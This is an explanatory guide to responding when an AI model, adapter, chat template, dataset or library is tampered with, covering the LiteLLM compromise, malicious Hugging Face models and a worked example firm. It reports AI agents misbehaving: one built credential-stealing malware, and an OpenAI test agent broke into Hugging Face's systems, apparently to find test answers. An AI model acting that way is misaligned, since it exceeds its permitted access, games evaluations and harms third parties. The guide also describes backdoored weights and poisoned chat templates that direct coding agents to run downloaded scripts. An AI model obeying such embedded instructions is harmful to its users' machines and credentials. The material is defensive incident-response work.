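# Responding to a compromised AI model, adapter, dataset or library

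## What can be compromised, and what the response involves

Most companies that build AI products download and adjust trained models, software libraries and datasets that other people publish. An attacker who tampers with one of these at its source can reach every company that later downloads it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise. The response starts when a team learns that someone has tampered with a part it has built on. It ends when the team knows which features the tampering affected, has rebuilt or replaced whatever it cannot trust, and has told the people who relied on those features.

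Much of this work comes from ordinary software security, where teams have dealt with bad library releases for years. Models are harder to deal with because a tampered model can do harm without running any malicious program, and because there may be other models built from it.

### The parts of an AI product

An artifact is any file or package that a team brings in and builds on. The most familiar kind is the library, a package of code that other programmers maintain and that a product uses for routine tasks. In 2024, people who installed one published AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's edition of guidance that eight national agencies support.

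A base model is a trained model that a team uses directly or trains further. It consists mainly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set. Teams usually download the weights as a few very large files from a hub such as Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. An adapter is a much smaller set of extra weights, often of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), that changes a base model's behaviour when software loads the two together. A firm can use one base model for several tasks by keeping a separate adapter for each.

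Datasets, the collections of examples that models learn from, can also be compromised. Tampering with them is called data poisoning. Deleting the bad rows does not fix a model that has already trained on them.

One easily overlooked component is the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the single stream of text a model reads, with markers to show who is speaking. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) classifies these templates as executable programs. It adds that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, lack a guarantee of template integrity comparable to the cryptographic proof of origin in mature software supply chains.

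A model's configuration file is mostly settings, but it can also name code in the model's repository for the loading library to fetch and run. Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, has a switch meant to forbid this. However, Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw in some versions that let a malicious model run code even with remote code switched off.

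Teams also make derived models from the ones they download. They fine-tune a model (train it further), merge its weights with those of other models, quantise it (store its weights at lower precision to save memory), or train a new model on its outputs.

Teams use a hash to tell whether two copies of an artifact are identical. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. Two files with matching hashes are identical but not necessarily safe. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian agency that published the same joint guidance, warns that such a check verifies a file only against its source and misses anything changed before publication. If an attacker has replaced a model on the publisher's own page, a fresh download will still match that page.

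A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The idea comes from manufacturing, and *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces it to First World War engineering drawings that itemised the parts of weapons. The survey illustrates why software needs an SBOM with Log4Shell, a flaw that came to light in December 2021 in a component embedded in more than ten million projects. Many organisations could not tell that they depended on that component.

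An ordinary SBOM may not cover the model, though. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the baseline from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, allows an SBOM to leave out non-code files, which could easily include weights and training data. An AIBOM fills that gap by listing models, datasets and their lineage, meaning what each one came from. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls the same thing an SBOM for AI. Its voluntary list of minimum elements includes a model's predecessor and a hash of the weights.

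### Code compromise and behaviour compromise

How a team should respond to a tampered artifact depends mainly on whether the tampering ran a program. A code compromise runs an attacker's program on the machine that installs or loads the artifact, which endangers that machine and every password or key the program can reach. A behaviour compromise changes a model's outputs without running a program on the host. It endangers the people and systems that rely on those outputs, and it can pass into derived models.

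JFrog, a software security company, reported a clear case of code compromise on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new Hugging Face account had published what looked like a tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The files held a credential stealer and no real weights. The configuration pointed to the attacker's code, so anyone who loaded the model with remote code allowed would run that code before the library read any weights. The code gathered keys and passwords from the machine and sent them to an attacker-controlled repository on Hugging Face, where the traffic would look much like normal use.

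JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the malicious model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested its payload on its own machine and so published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, this time without weight files, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no outside victim.

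If a team had loaded that model, deleting it would have achieved very little, because the stolen keys would still work. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026), by HiddenLayer, another security company, describes a similar case, in which a fake copy of an OpenAI release had passed 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run files from the repository on Windows to treat the whole system as compromised and to reimage it (wipe and reinstall it) rather than clean it up.

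A behaviour compromise calls for different work, since the machine itself may be uncompromised. ASD's ACSC distinguishes between tampering that makes a model worse in general, tampering that biases it or impairs its handling of one category of data, and backdoors. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The model works normally until then, which makes it hard for a team to decide whether the model is safe to keep.

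A real example followed three days after JFrog's report, when malspark, a project that scans public models for malware, found three models on Hugging Face with doctored chat templates. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), whenever a user typed a certain very common phrase, these models gave AI coding agents with command-line access instructions to download and run a script. Loading the models did nothing to the host, so the harm depended on whether an agent followed the instructions.

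This case is borderline because an agent that obeyed would turn a behaviour compromise into a code compromise. The agent's machine would then need the same treatment as one that had loaded JFrog's fake Llama. The case is also easy to repair, because the trigger sat in a separate script that a team can inspect and replace, whereas a backdoor in the weights has no separate part to remove. Evidence about backdoors in weights comes largely from experiments, although ASD's ACSC reports that attackers are already poisoning training data.

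Most of the hubs' defences address code compromise. Older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run a program as the file opens. The newer safetensors format stores only data, and scanners check pickle files for malicious code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, concludes that safetensors reduces attacks at loading but does not address malicious behaviour in the model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that no file format or scanner could address it, because a conditional behaviour stored in weights looks like any other ability until it is triggered.

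Researchers do try to detect backdoors from a model's weights, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tests one such method. But a team responding to an incident will usually have the result of an ordinary file scan, and a clean result is evidence about code that reveals very little about the model's behaviour.

### Why a model is harder to recall than a library

When the maintainers of a library discover a bad release, they can withdraw it from the registry, and every user can search for a single name and version number. For most teams, this search finds most uses of the release, but it can miss cases such as code that developers have pasted into their own projects. CISA advises tracking borrowed code as a dependency for this reason.

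Fine-tuning, merging or quantising a model writes a new file with a new hash, and whoever did the work usually gives it a new name and uploads it from a different account. A search for the original's hash will find only exact copies. The tampering may still be present in the modified versions. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites earlier work on backdoored adapters that spread through merges and re-uploads, and *Malice in Agentland* and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) both found that backdoors can survive fine-tuning on clean data. In the extreme case, someone trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model need not contain any part of the original file, so comparing files would not connect the two.

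Removing a model from one registry also doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 held models in GGUF, a format popular for running quantised models on one's own computer. The scan found five malicious repositories: the three with agent instructions and two more that hid a Windows trojan. Hugging Face disabled them, but one copy was still live on Ollama, a separate service for local models, when Faisal (2026) wrote *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The takedown also could not undo the 2,428 downloads made before it.

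Signatures that stayed with a model would at least help identify exact copies. Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes adoption as limited and finds no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms. For now, a team tracing the descendants of a compromised model has to rely mostly on its own records of what each model was built from.

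### The sequence of tasks

The response breaks down into eight tasks.

| Task | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Read the disclosure | What did the attacker change, when, and could it run code? |
| Limit the damage | What has to stop now, and which credentials need changing? |
| Trace the affected features | Which features depend on the artifact, and through what? |
| Pin to a known-good version | Which exact version is there reason to trust? |
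| Repair, retrain or replace | Which derived models can stay, and which must the team rebuild? |
| Retest the features | Does each feature work safely with its new parts? |
| Update the bill of materials | Does the record match what is now running? |
| Tell those affected (from the first hours, alongside every other task) | Who needs to know what, and by when? |

The order matters, since it makes little sense to retrain an adapter before choosing its base model. Notification is the exception because it starts in the first hours and continues as the facts become clearer. At first, the team may know little more than what the publisher has announced.

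The first task depends on the exposure window, the period in which someone fetching the artifact could have received the tampered version. The start and end of this window can be unclear. In the two malspark models with the trojan, the malware was in the file from the start, but the template that triggered it was only added on 26 November. People who downloaded the same model under the same name a day apart could therefore have quite different problems.

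Tracing means looking for impact paths, which are chains of dependencies that lead from the compromised artifact to a feature users see. A version is known-good if there is positive evidence that it predates or escaped the tampering, and an absence of complaints does not count as evidence. Pinning an artifact means setting the software to use one exact version of it, ideally identified by hash. Revalidation means retesting a feature after its components change and before it returns to normal service. The notice to customers can include a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, a machine-readable statement of whether a known flaw affects a product.

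### An invented firm

The firm in this example is invented, as are its dates and numbers. It sells customer-support software to 40 businesses, and most of its AI features depend on one open-weight base model, M. On 5 March the firm updated its copy of M by downloading the branch "main", a label that points to whatever the publisher uploaded last. Over the next few days it built on the new copy.

| Artifact | What it does | Where it came from |
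|---|---|---|
| M | Base model for summaries and reply drafts | Fetched from "main" on 5 March |
| A1 | Adapter for ticket summaries | Trained on 6 March on the new copy of M |
| A2 | Adapter for reply drafts | Trained on 24 February on the earlier copy of M; now runs on the new one |
| Q | 4-bit (quantised) build of M with A1 | Shipped to six customers who run it on their own premises |
| C | Classifier that routes tickets | Trained on 50,000 labels that M produced on 8 March |
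| E | Embedding model for search, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings | Unrelated to M, but runs on the same hosts |

On 12 March, M's publisher announces that someone hijacked its account and replaced the weights on 3 March. The firm downloaded its copy on 5 March and has been using it for a week.

It is unclear from the announcement whether the new files could run code, or whether the intruder also changed the template or configuration. The answer determines whether search is affected. If the tampering changed only M's behaviour, E is unaffected, because it shares only hardware with M. If loading M ran the attacker's code, that code ran on hosts that also serve search, and any credentials on those hosts may have been exposed.

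## Reading the disclosure and acting in the first hours

Early disclosures often contain as little detail as the announcement about M, because people write them while still investigating. Corrections follow over the next few days, but a team has to act on the first version.

### What to extract from a disclosure

The team needs the exact name and version of every tampered artifact, and a hash of each tampered file if anyone has published one. The team can use a hash to recognise a copy that a colleague has renamed or moved. M's publisher gave no hashes, so the firm's first message to the publisher should ask for the hashes of the tampered files and of the last good versions.

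It also needs the exposure window, with a time zone. The publisher may know when the bad files went up and came down, but a team can remain exposed for longer, because an internal mirror or a saved container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run) can keep supplying a file after the registry has removed it.

If the disclosure doesn't make clear whether this is a code compromise or a behaviour compromise, the team should assume that the tampering ran code until someone has examined the files. If that assumption is wrong, the team loses perhaps a day to changing keys and rebuilding machines, whereas wrongly treating a code compromise as a behaviour compromise leaves an attacker with working keys.

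Many disclosures list indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file names, network domains or background services. A match is strong evidence of infection, but finding none is weaker evidence that a system is clean, because the list may be incomplete and the team's logs may not go back far enough.

The team should also note who made each claim and how they know. Maintainers know which releases they made themselves, a registry has logs of uploads and downloads, and a security company may have analyzed the malware. News reports mostly repeat what one of these sources has said. Where accounts conflict, the team should prefer the source that could measure the disputed fact.

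### How an OSV record lists affected versions

OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is a public, machine-readable database of flaws and malicious releases in open-source packages. Its record PYSEC-2026-2, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), covers a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a product call more than 100 language models through one interface.

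| Field | Content in PYSEC-2026-2 | What a team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and alias | PYSEC-2026-2, also MAL-2026-2144 | Recognise the same incident in another database |
| Package | litellm, in the PyPI ecosystem | Match it against installed packages and SBOMs |
| Range | Introduced in 1.82.7, last affected 1.82.8 | Flag any version from the first to the last, inclusive |
| Versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Check for exact matches |
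| References | Two links to malicious lines of code, one bug report, three articles | Check the evidence directly |
| Dates (UTC) | Published 24 March, 16:15; modified 25 March, 16:45 | See how old the information is |

A scanner can use either the version range or the list of versions, which match here. The range ends at a last affected version and includes no fixed version. LiteLLM had no clean new release on 25 March, when OSV last modified the record. The range also covers only one incident, so the record will not flag version 1.107.0, a malicious release that followed in October.

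The record has no field for file hashes and gives no exposure window. This matters little for a Python package because PyPI, the main public registry for Python, does not let a publisher replace a file with a different one under the same name, so a version number identifies the contents fairly well. The firm downloaded M from the branch "main", where files can be replaced under the same name, so a similar record for M would need a hash or the identifier of a specific upload.

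OSV published the record more than five and a half hours after the malicious releases went up. Until then, automatic scans against its database would not have alerted a team to the compromise.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used in the automated pipeline that checked their code. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, this exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers used to upload two malicious releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the attackers appear to have uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so people who installed from there were not affected.

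Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in one file, the LiteLLM proxy server. Version 1.82.8 had the same code and an extra file, litellm_init.pth. The malware collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens (Kubernetes runs containers across many machines). OSV also lists Git and Docker credentials, command histories, cryptocurrency wallet keys and secrets stored in Amazon's cloud. The malware sent all this to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. It then installed a background service named "System Telemetry Service", which contacted a second domain for further instructions.

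The table lists the events in order. LiteLLM gives 10:39 as the start time, and the next two times come from adding PyPI's intervals to it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March, 10:39 | The malicious releases become available |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload |
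| 16:15 | OSV publishes its record |
| 25 March | LiteLLM adds scripts for searching build logs |
| 26 March | LiteLLM adds the second domain to its indicators |
| 27 March | LiteLLM adds hashes of earlier releases it has checked |
| 30 March | LiteLLM releases 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline |

Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. This is not the number of victims, since one build pipeline can download a package many times a day. PyPI received 13 reports from users. The same Trivy attack led to malicious releases of another package, telnyx, which PyPI's system quarantined automatically based on reports from trusted users. The telnyx releases still stayed available for longer, at 3 hours 42 minutes. The first report took 1 hour 45 minutes to arrive, and the quarantine came almost two hours after that. A team cannot count on a registry to quarantine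 a bad release before the team's automated builds fetch it, particularly because many installs take the newest version.

LiteLLM reported in its update that the packages were online for "about 40 minutes". That figure spread, and *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) still used it at the end of August. PyPI's figure of two and a half hours is better because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

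A team should search its logs for the full period from 10:39 to 16:00, because LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package in that window and searching a few extra hours takes little time. LiteLLM's published scripts cover 08:00 to 12:44 by default, which misses almost the last half hour of the exposure by PyPI's timing. They also default to the current day's logs, so a team that ran them on 26 March without changing the date would have searched the wrong day and found nothing.

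The sources also disagree about when the malware ran. According to PyPI's report, it ran on installation. According to OSV, it ran when a program imported any part of the package. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), a notice sent to a security mailing list the same day, relays a finding that the extra file in 1.82.8 runs every time Python starts, even if nothing imports LiteLLM. A team that had installed 1.82.8 but never used it might have concluded from OSV's description that its machines were safe. Until such a conflict is resolved, the team should act on the account in which more machines are at risk.

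Updates after the first day also changed what teams had to do. Anyone who searched their network logs on 25 March needed to search again on the 26th, when LiteLLM added the second domain. It helps to save a dated copy of each version of a disclosure and have one person check for changes. That person should follow the registry and independent researchers as well as the project's own discussion thread, because an attacker with a maintainer's credentials may be able to close the thread, and anyone with enough fake accounts can flood it.

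An estimate of the damage took five months to appear. According to paddo, the security company CloudSEK estimated on 11 August that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, based on stolen data that the attackers had left in public. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, more cautiously describes the credentials as possibly exposed. An affected company that waited to be told would have left its keys unchanged for those five months.

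### The order of containment

Containment means stopping the harm from spreading before repairing it. For a code compromise, the order of the steps depends on what gets worse with delay and which steps would fail if taken too early.

The first step is to stop new installs and builds by blocking the bad versions at the team's internal mirror and pausing automatic updates and build pipelines. This takes minutes, is easy to reverse, and leaves fewer machines to clean. A team that publishes its own packages should pause those releases too. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use keys stolen from one project to tamper with the next, which is how they compromised LiteLLM.

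Next, the team isolates every host that installed or ran the artifact by cutting its network access, but leaves the power on. A connected host can receive new instructions, and switching it off would erase its memory. Isolating the original host may not be enough. On Kubernetes, the LiteLLM malware also created a new pod, a group of containers that may run on a different machine, so the team has to search the whole cluster.

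After cutting the network, the team copies the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry group's guidance for companies that run AI systems, recommends the reverse order, with forensic copies made before containment. That makes sense for a misbehaving model, because containing it might mean overwriting the weights or clearing an agent's memory. With a credential stealer, the delay gives the attacker more time, and cutting the network leaves the disk and memory as they were. The copying still has to come before any cleaning. In LiteLLM's instructions, the step to remove the extra file immediately appears two lines before any mention of preserving evidence, so a team that followed them in order would delete the best proof of which version it had.

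The next step is to replace credentials, although the team can start revoking keys earlier. Revoking a key makes the stolen copy useless, and the team can do it from any clean machine as soon as it knows which keys were exposed. Issuing new keys has to wait until the affected hosts are isolated, because a new key placed on an infected host is likely to be stolen too. The team should treat every credential the malware could have read as stolen, even if there is no sign that it left the machine. The team should also check its cloud accounts for users or keys it did not create, since revoking a stolen key doesn't remove any new ones the thief made with it.

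LiteLLM missed this step before its second compromise. In May 2026 the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. In October an attacker used that key to reach the project's GitHub repositories. Arghire (2026) describes in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* how stolen GitHub tokens were then used both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

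The resulting version, 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI for about two hours on 21 October. Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, so a team that waited until the next morning to change its keys would have been too late.

The October attack also reached people who had been safe in March. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the project's own release pipeline sent the bad version to its container registries as well as to PyPI, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). A team has to work out its exposure again for each incident, even when the package is the same.

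The team purges caches and images last because this takes longest, and the pause on builds keeps them from doing harm in the meantime. The team has to find every place that may hold a copy, including package caches, internal mirrors and any container image built during the window. If it misses one, the next build can put the malware back on a clean machine. It should keep one sealed copy as evidence.

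### Why downgrading alone fails

Rolling back to the previous version, the obvious response to a bad release, would have left most of the LiteLLM problem in place. It would only have replaced the malicious package with 1.82.6, which the maintainers had checked and listed as clean.

When Python starts, it reads any file ending in .pth in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files normally tell Python where else to look for code, but they can also contain code for Python to run. The extra file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 did, so its code ran whenever any Python program started, including pip, the tool that installs Python packages. In an affected installation, using pip to downgrade LiteLLM would therefore start the malware again before changing anything. Running "pip show litellm", the first check that LiteLLM's update recommends, would also start it.

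LiteLLM's other check is safer because it searches the disk for the extra file without starting Python. However, its example covers only one folder for one version of Python, and many machines have several installations. Changing the package's version doesn't remove the background service or the Kubernetes pod, which are separate from the package, or disable the stolen keys. OSV therefore advises isolating and reviewing the whole environment, and rebuilding the machine is usually simpler than proving that nothing remains.

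Attackers used the same technique again in October. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes credential theft through files that run when Python starts.

### When only the model's behaviour has changed

The firm first assumes that M ran code. It blocks downloads from the publisher, pauses its builds and takes its four model hosts off the network. This also stops search, because the embedding model E runs on the same machines. An engineer copies M's files to an isolated computer and reads them without loading the model. The weights are in safetensors format. The configuration names no outside code, and the configuration and chat template both match the February versions in the firm's code repository.

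By the evening the firm has good evidence that only the weights changed. It replaces the nine credentials on those hosts anyway, because that takes one person an afternoon and the engineer could have missed something. It restores search on freshly built machines. The firm is now dealing with a behaviour compromise and must quickly decide what to do with the features that use M. It has three main choices.

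Switching a feature off is the only choice that works without any knowledge of the tampering, and nobody knows yet what M's new weights do or what might trigger them. Losing the feature can be serious if the model does something protective, such as filtering abuse. Switching off is the natural choice where people can do the work by hand for a few days, or where the model's output takes effect before anyone reads it.

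Restricting the model's tools is a good option for agents, because an agent that can no longer run commands or send email can do much less damage but can still answer users' questions. This would have worked well against the doctored chat templates that malspark found, which relied on agents running a script. It doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, such as a summary that leaves out a complaint.

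Falling back to an older model is the most attractive option because it keeps the feature running at close to its usual quality. It also needs the most evidence, since the team must have a copy from before the tampering and some reason to trust it. The older model may have flaws that the update was meant to fix, and adapters trained on the newer version may not work well with it.

The Coalition for Secure AI also lists stricter content filters and human review as temporary measures. A filter is a poor defence against a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. Human review works better, but only when the reviewer can see the mistake. A reviewer will notice a rude or absurd draft reply, but must read the whole ticket to tell whether a summary has left something out.

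The firm switches off both summaries and reply drafts. Its customers' staff can read tickets and write replies themselves, and nobody yet knows whether the firm still has the February copy of M. The firm cannot switch off Q, the build that six customers run on their own premises, so someone has to phone those customers.

### Who makes the decision

A model that brings in revenue is hard to switch off if nobody is sure who is allowed to do it. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes an example table of responsibilities, in which "responsible" marks whoever does the work and "accountable" marks whoever has the final say. The rows below are the ones that matter in the first hours.

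| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |

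The incident commander, the person running the response, decides whether to take the model offline, and an engineer carries it out. This split makes sense because the engineer who built a feature may be slow to believe it is dangerous, and the commander can weigh the model against everything else that is going wrong. Lawyers give advice before the model is taken offline. The table sets no limit on how long to wait for them, so a company should set one in advance, perhaps half an hour, after which the commander can go ahead without their advice.

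The framework tells companies to adapt the table, and they will need to do so for a supply-chain incident. The table has no row for revoking credentials or isolating hosts, which in many companies is the job of an IT team that the table also omits. It also has no column for whoever owns the product and knows which customers depend on it. In a firm as small as the one in the example, two or three people may share all the roles, but the commander should still be someone other than the engineer doing the investigation.

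The framework also maps its advice onto SP 800-61r3, the 2025 edition of the incident-response guide from NIST, the US standards institute. The guide groups the work under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The coalition puts deciding who may send new model weights to production under Govern, and the inventory of models and datasets under Identify. Respond includes swapping to a safe snapshot and revoking leaked keys, while Recover includes retraining from a trusted baseline and testing before a full return to service.

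This division matters because Respond depends on work that a team has to do beforehand. The team can swap to a safe snapshot only if someone kept one, and it can decide quickly only if the company has already settled who makes the decision. The division also separates falling back from repair. The team can run the older model for now and decide what to run permanently later, when it has better evidence.

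Few detailed playbooks exist yet for this kind of incident. The framework's sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection and attacks on an agent's memory, but not a tampered model or library from an outside publisher. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which AI security work would be most cost-effective. Incident-response playbooks suited to AI supply chains ranked third.

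### When the disclosure covers a whole hub

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A disclosure like this doesn't identify a bad version to search for, so every customer of the hub has to wonder whether the files they downloaded are the ones the publishers uploaded.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (the applications people host on the site). It made a stronger claim about the company's own container images and published packages, which it described as "verified clean".

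As evidence for the second claim, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the images and packages matched their expected hashes, so nobody had altered them after Hugging Face built them. A match could not rule out a change to the source code before the build, and the intruder had obtained write access to some of Hugging Face's code repositories. The review therefore also looked for unauthorised commits (saved changes to the code) and found none.

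"No evidence of tampering" means that investigators looked and found nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to notice a change. Suppose a customer had put the chance that the intruder altered one of its models at 2 per cent. If the investigation would have caught nine out of ten such changes, finding none lowers the chance to about 0.2 per cent. If it would have caught only half, the chance is still about 1 per cent. On 16 July a customer had little basis for judging which detection rate was closer to the truth, since Hugging Face was still assessing the effects and had published few details.

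Hugging Face's later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July and gave much better grounds for confidence. Investigators had recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test it was trying to pass, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

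This is a stronger claim than the one on 16 July, and it fits the agent's apparent goal of finding answers. But Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings are limited to the records investigators examined, and that the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't mean the intruder couldn't have made one. noze notes that the report came from the victim and that no independent forensic team had yet confirmed it.

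Hugging Face also kept editing the report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noticed a change within two days. Dubach lists corrections to the length of the campaign, the description of the five datasets and the role of other companies. None of these corrections changes the finding about hosted models.

This was enough for most customers to keep using the hub, with a few easy checks. Hugging Face recommended replacing access tokens and reviewing recent account activity. A customer that publishes models should also check the history of its repositories for changes its staff didn't make.

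For downloaded models, the relevant dates are 11 to 13 July, when the agent was active inside Hugging Face's systems. A team that downloaded a model before then can compare its hash with that of the same version on the hub today. A team that first downloaded the model later needs a hash from somewhere other than the hub, such as the publisher's website or another company that downloaded the model in June. Few teams will check every model they use, so they should start with the ones whose outputs nobody reviews.

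## Tracing which features are affected

The firm switched off summaries and reply drafts within hours because everyone knew they ran on M. Other features may depend on M in ways nobody remembers, and some may still be running. To find them, the team has to follow every impact path from the tampered artifact to something a user sees.

### Following the paths through a graph

It helps to draw the firm's products as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are artifacts, builds and features. A build here means a container image or machine that the team has set up to run particular artifacts. Each edge points from a source to something that depends on it, and has one of eight types: installed in, loaded by, fine-tuned from, merged into, quantised from, trained on, trained on outputs of, and evaluated with.

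*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar graph of all public models. Its edges represent changes to a model's weights, such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. A response team needs more types of edge, because tampering can also spread through training data, test data and shared machines.

In their atlas, each node is a model at one point in its training. A team should likewise give every version its own node. The firm has used two copies of M, which it can label M-Feb and M-Mar. If M had a single node, the adapter A2 would appear to come from the tampered weights, although the firm trained A2 more than a week before downloading them.

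The search itself is short:

```
start from: every artifact whose hash matches a tampered file, and
            every copy without a known hash that someone fetched
            during the exposure window

for each starting artifact:
    follow(artifact, effect = code, behaviour or both, path = [artifact])

follow(node, effect, path):
    if node is a feature:
        record the feature, the path, its edge types and the effect
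    for each edge leaving node:
        skip it if its target is already on the path
        skip it if the link ended before the tampered copy arrived
        passed = the part of the effect that this edge type can carry
        if anything passed:
            follow(target of edge, passed, path + edge)
```

Without hashes from M's publisher, the firm computes the hash of its own 5 March download and searches for it everywhere it stores files. It also has to look for copies that someone fetched separately, which may have different hashes because the attacker may have uploaded more than one version.

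The end of the exposure window applies only to the original download. If the firm had trained another adapter on M-Mar in June, long after the publisher restored the good files, that adapter would still be suspect. The start of the window applies to every step of a path, because nothing finished before the tampered copy arrived can have come from it.

The search records every path to a feature, not just the first. A feature with two paths needs two repairs, and a team that knew of only one path would put the feature back into service with the other unrepaired.

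### What each type of edge passes on

Without the line in the pseudocode about what an edge can carry, the search would flag nearly everything, since most of a company's software is connected somehow.

| Edge type | If the tampering runs code | If it changes only behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in | Passes to the build and to everything else that runs on it | Passes nothing to the other software there |
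| Loaded by | Passes if loading the file can run a program | Passes straight to users through the outputs |
| Fine-tuned from | Passes to the training machine, and to the new model if its files keep the code | May pass |
| Merged into | As for fine-tuning | May pass, perhaps weakened |
| Quantised from | As for fine-tuning | Likely to pass, since the weights are nearly the same |
| Trained on (a dataset) | Passes to the training machine if loading the data ran a program | May pass |
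| Trained on outputs of | Passes to the machine that ran the first model | May pass through the outputs |
| Evaluated with | Passes to the machine that ran the test | Leaves the model unchanged but casts doubt on its results |

In a code compromise, the "installed in" edge type has the widest reach. An attacker's program can steal credentials and alter other files on the machine, so every artifact the team has since built there is also suspect.

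Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) describe in *TAIBOM* a design for AI bills of materials that links training code to the weights it produced, and the weights to the system that runs them. A team could use these links to trace a flaw in a training library to every model trained with it. The paper argues that the main existing formats link such a flaw to the package but not to the model. A team with an ordinary SBOM should therefore check by hand which models it trained while the flawed library was installed.

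Fine-tuning, merging and training on outputs are marked "may pass" because whether they pass on the tampering depends on the attack and the training. The team doesn't need to know how likely that is at this stage, because the trace is for deciding what to examine, and it's enough to know that an edge might carry the tampering.

"Evaluated with" is easy to forget because the product doesn't contain the test data. If someone altered a set of test questions so that a dangerous answer counted as correct, the tested model would be unchanged, but the team would have lost its reason for believing the model was safe to release. The same applies when a team uses one model to grade another and the grader is compromised. Features affected in these ways need new tests but may not need new components.

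### How far one public model spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced real paths of this kind. They searched public code, software packages, fine-tuned models and Spaces for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for problems such as unsafe file formats. A flag doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker tampered with the model.

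| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What those models had reached |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

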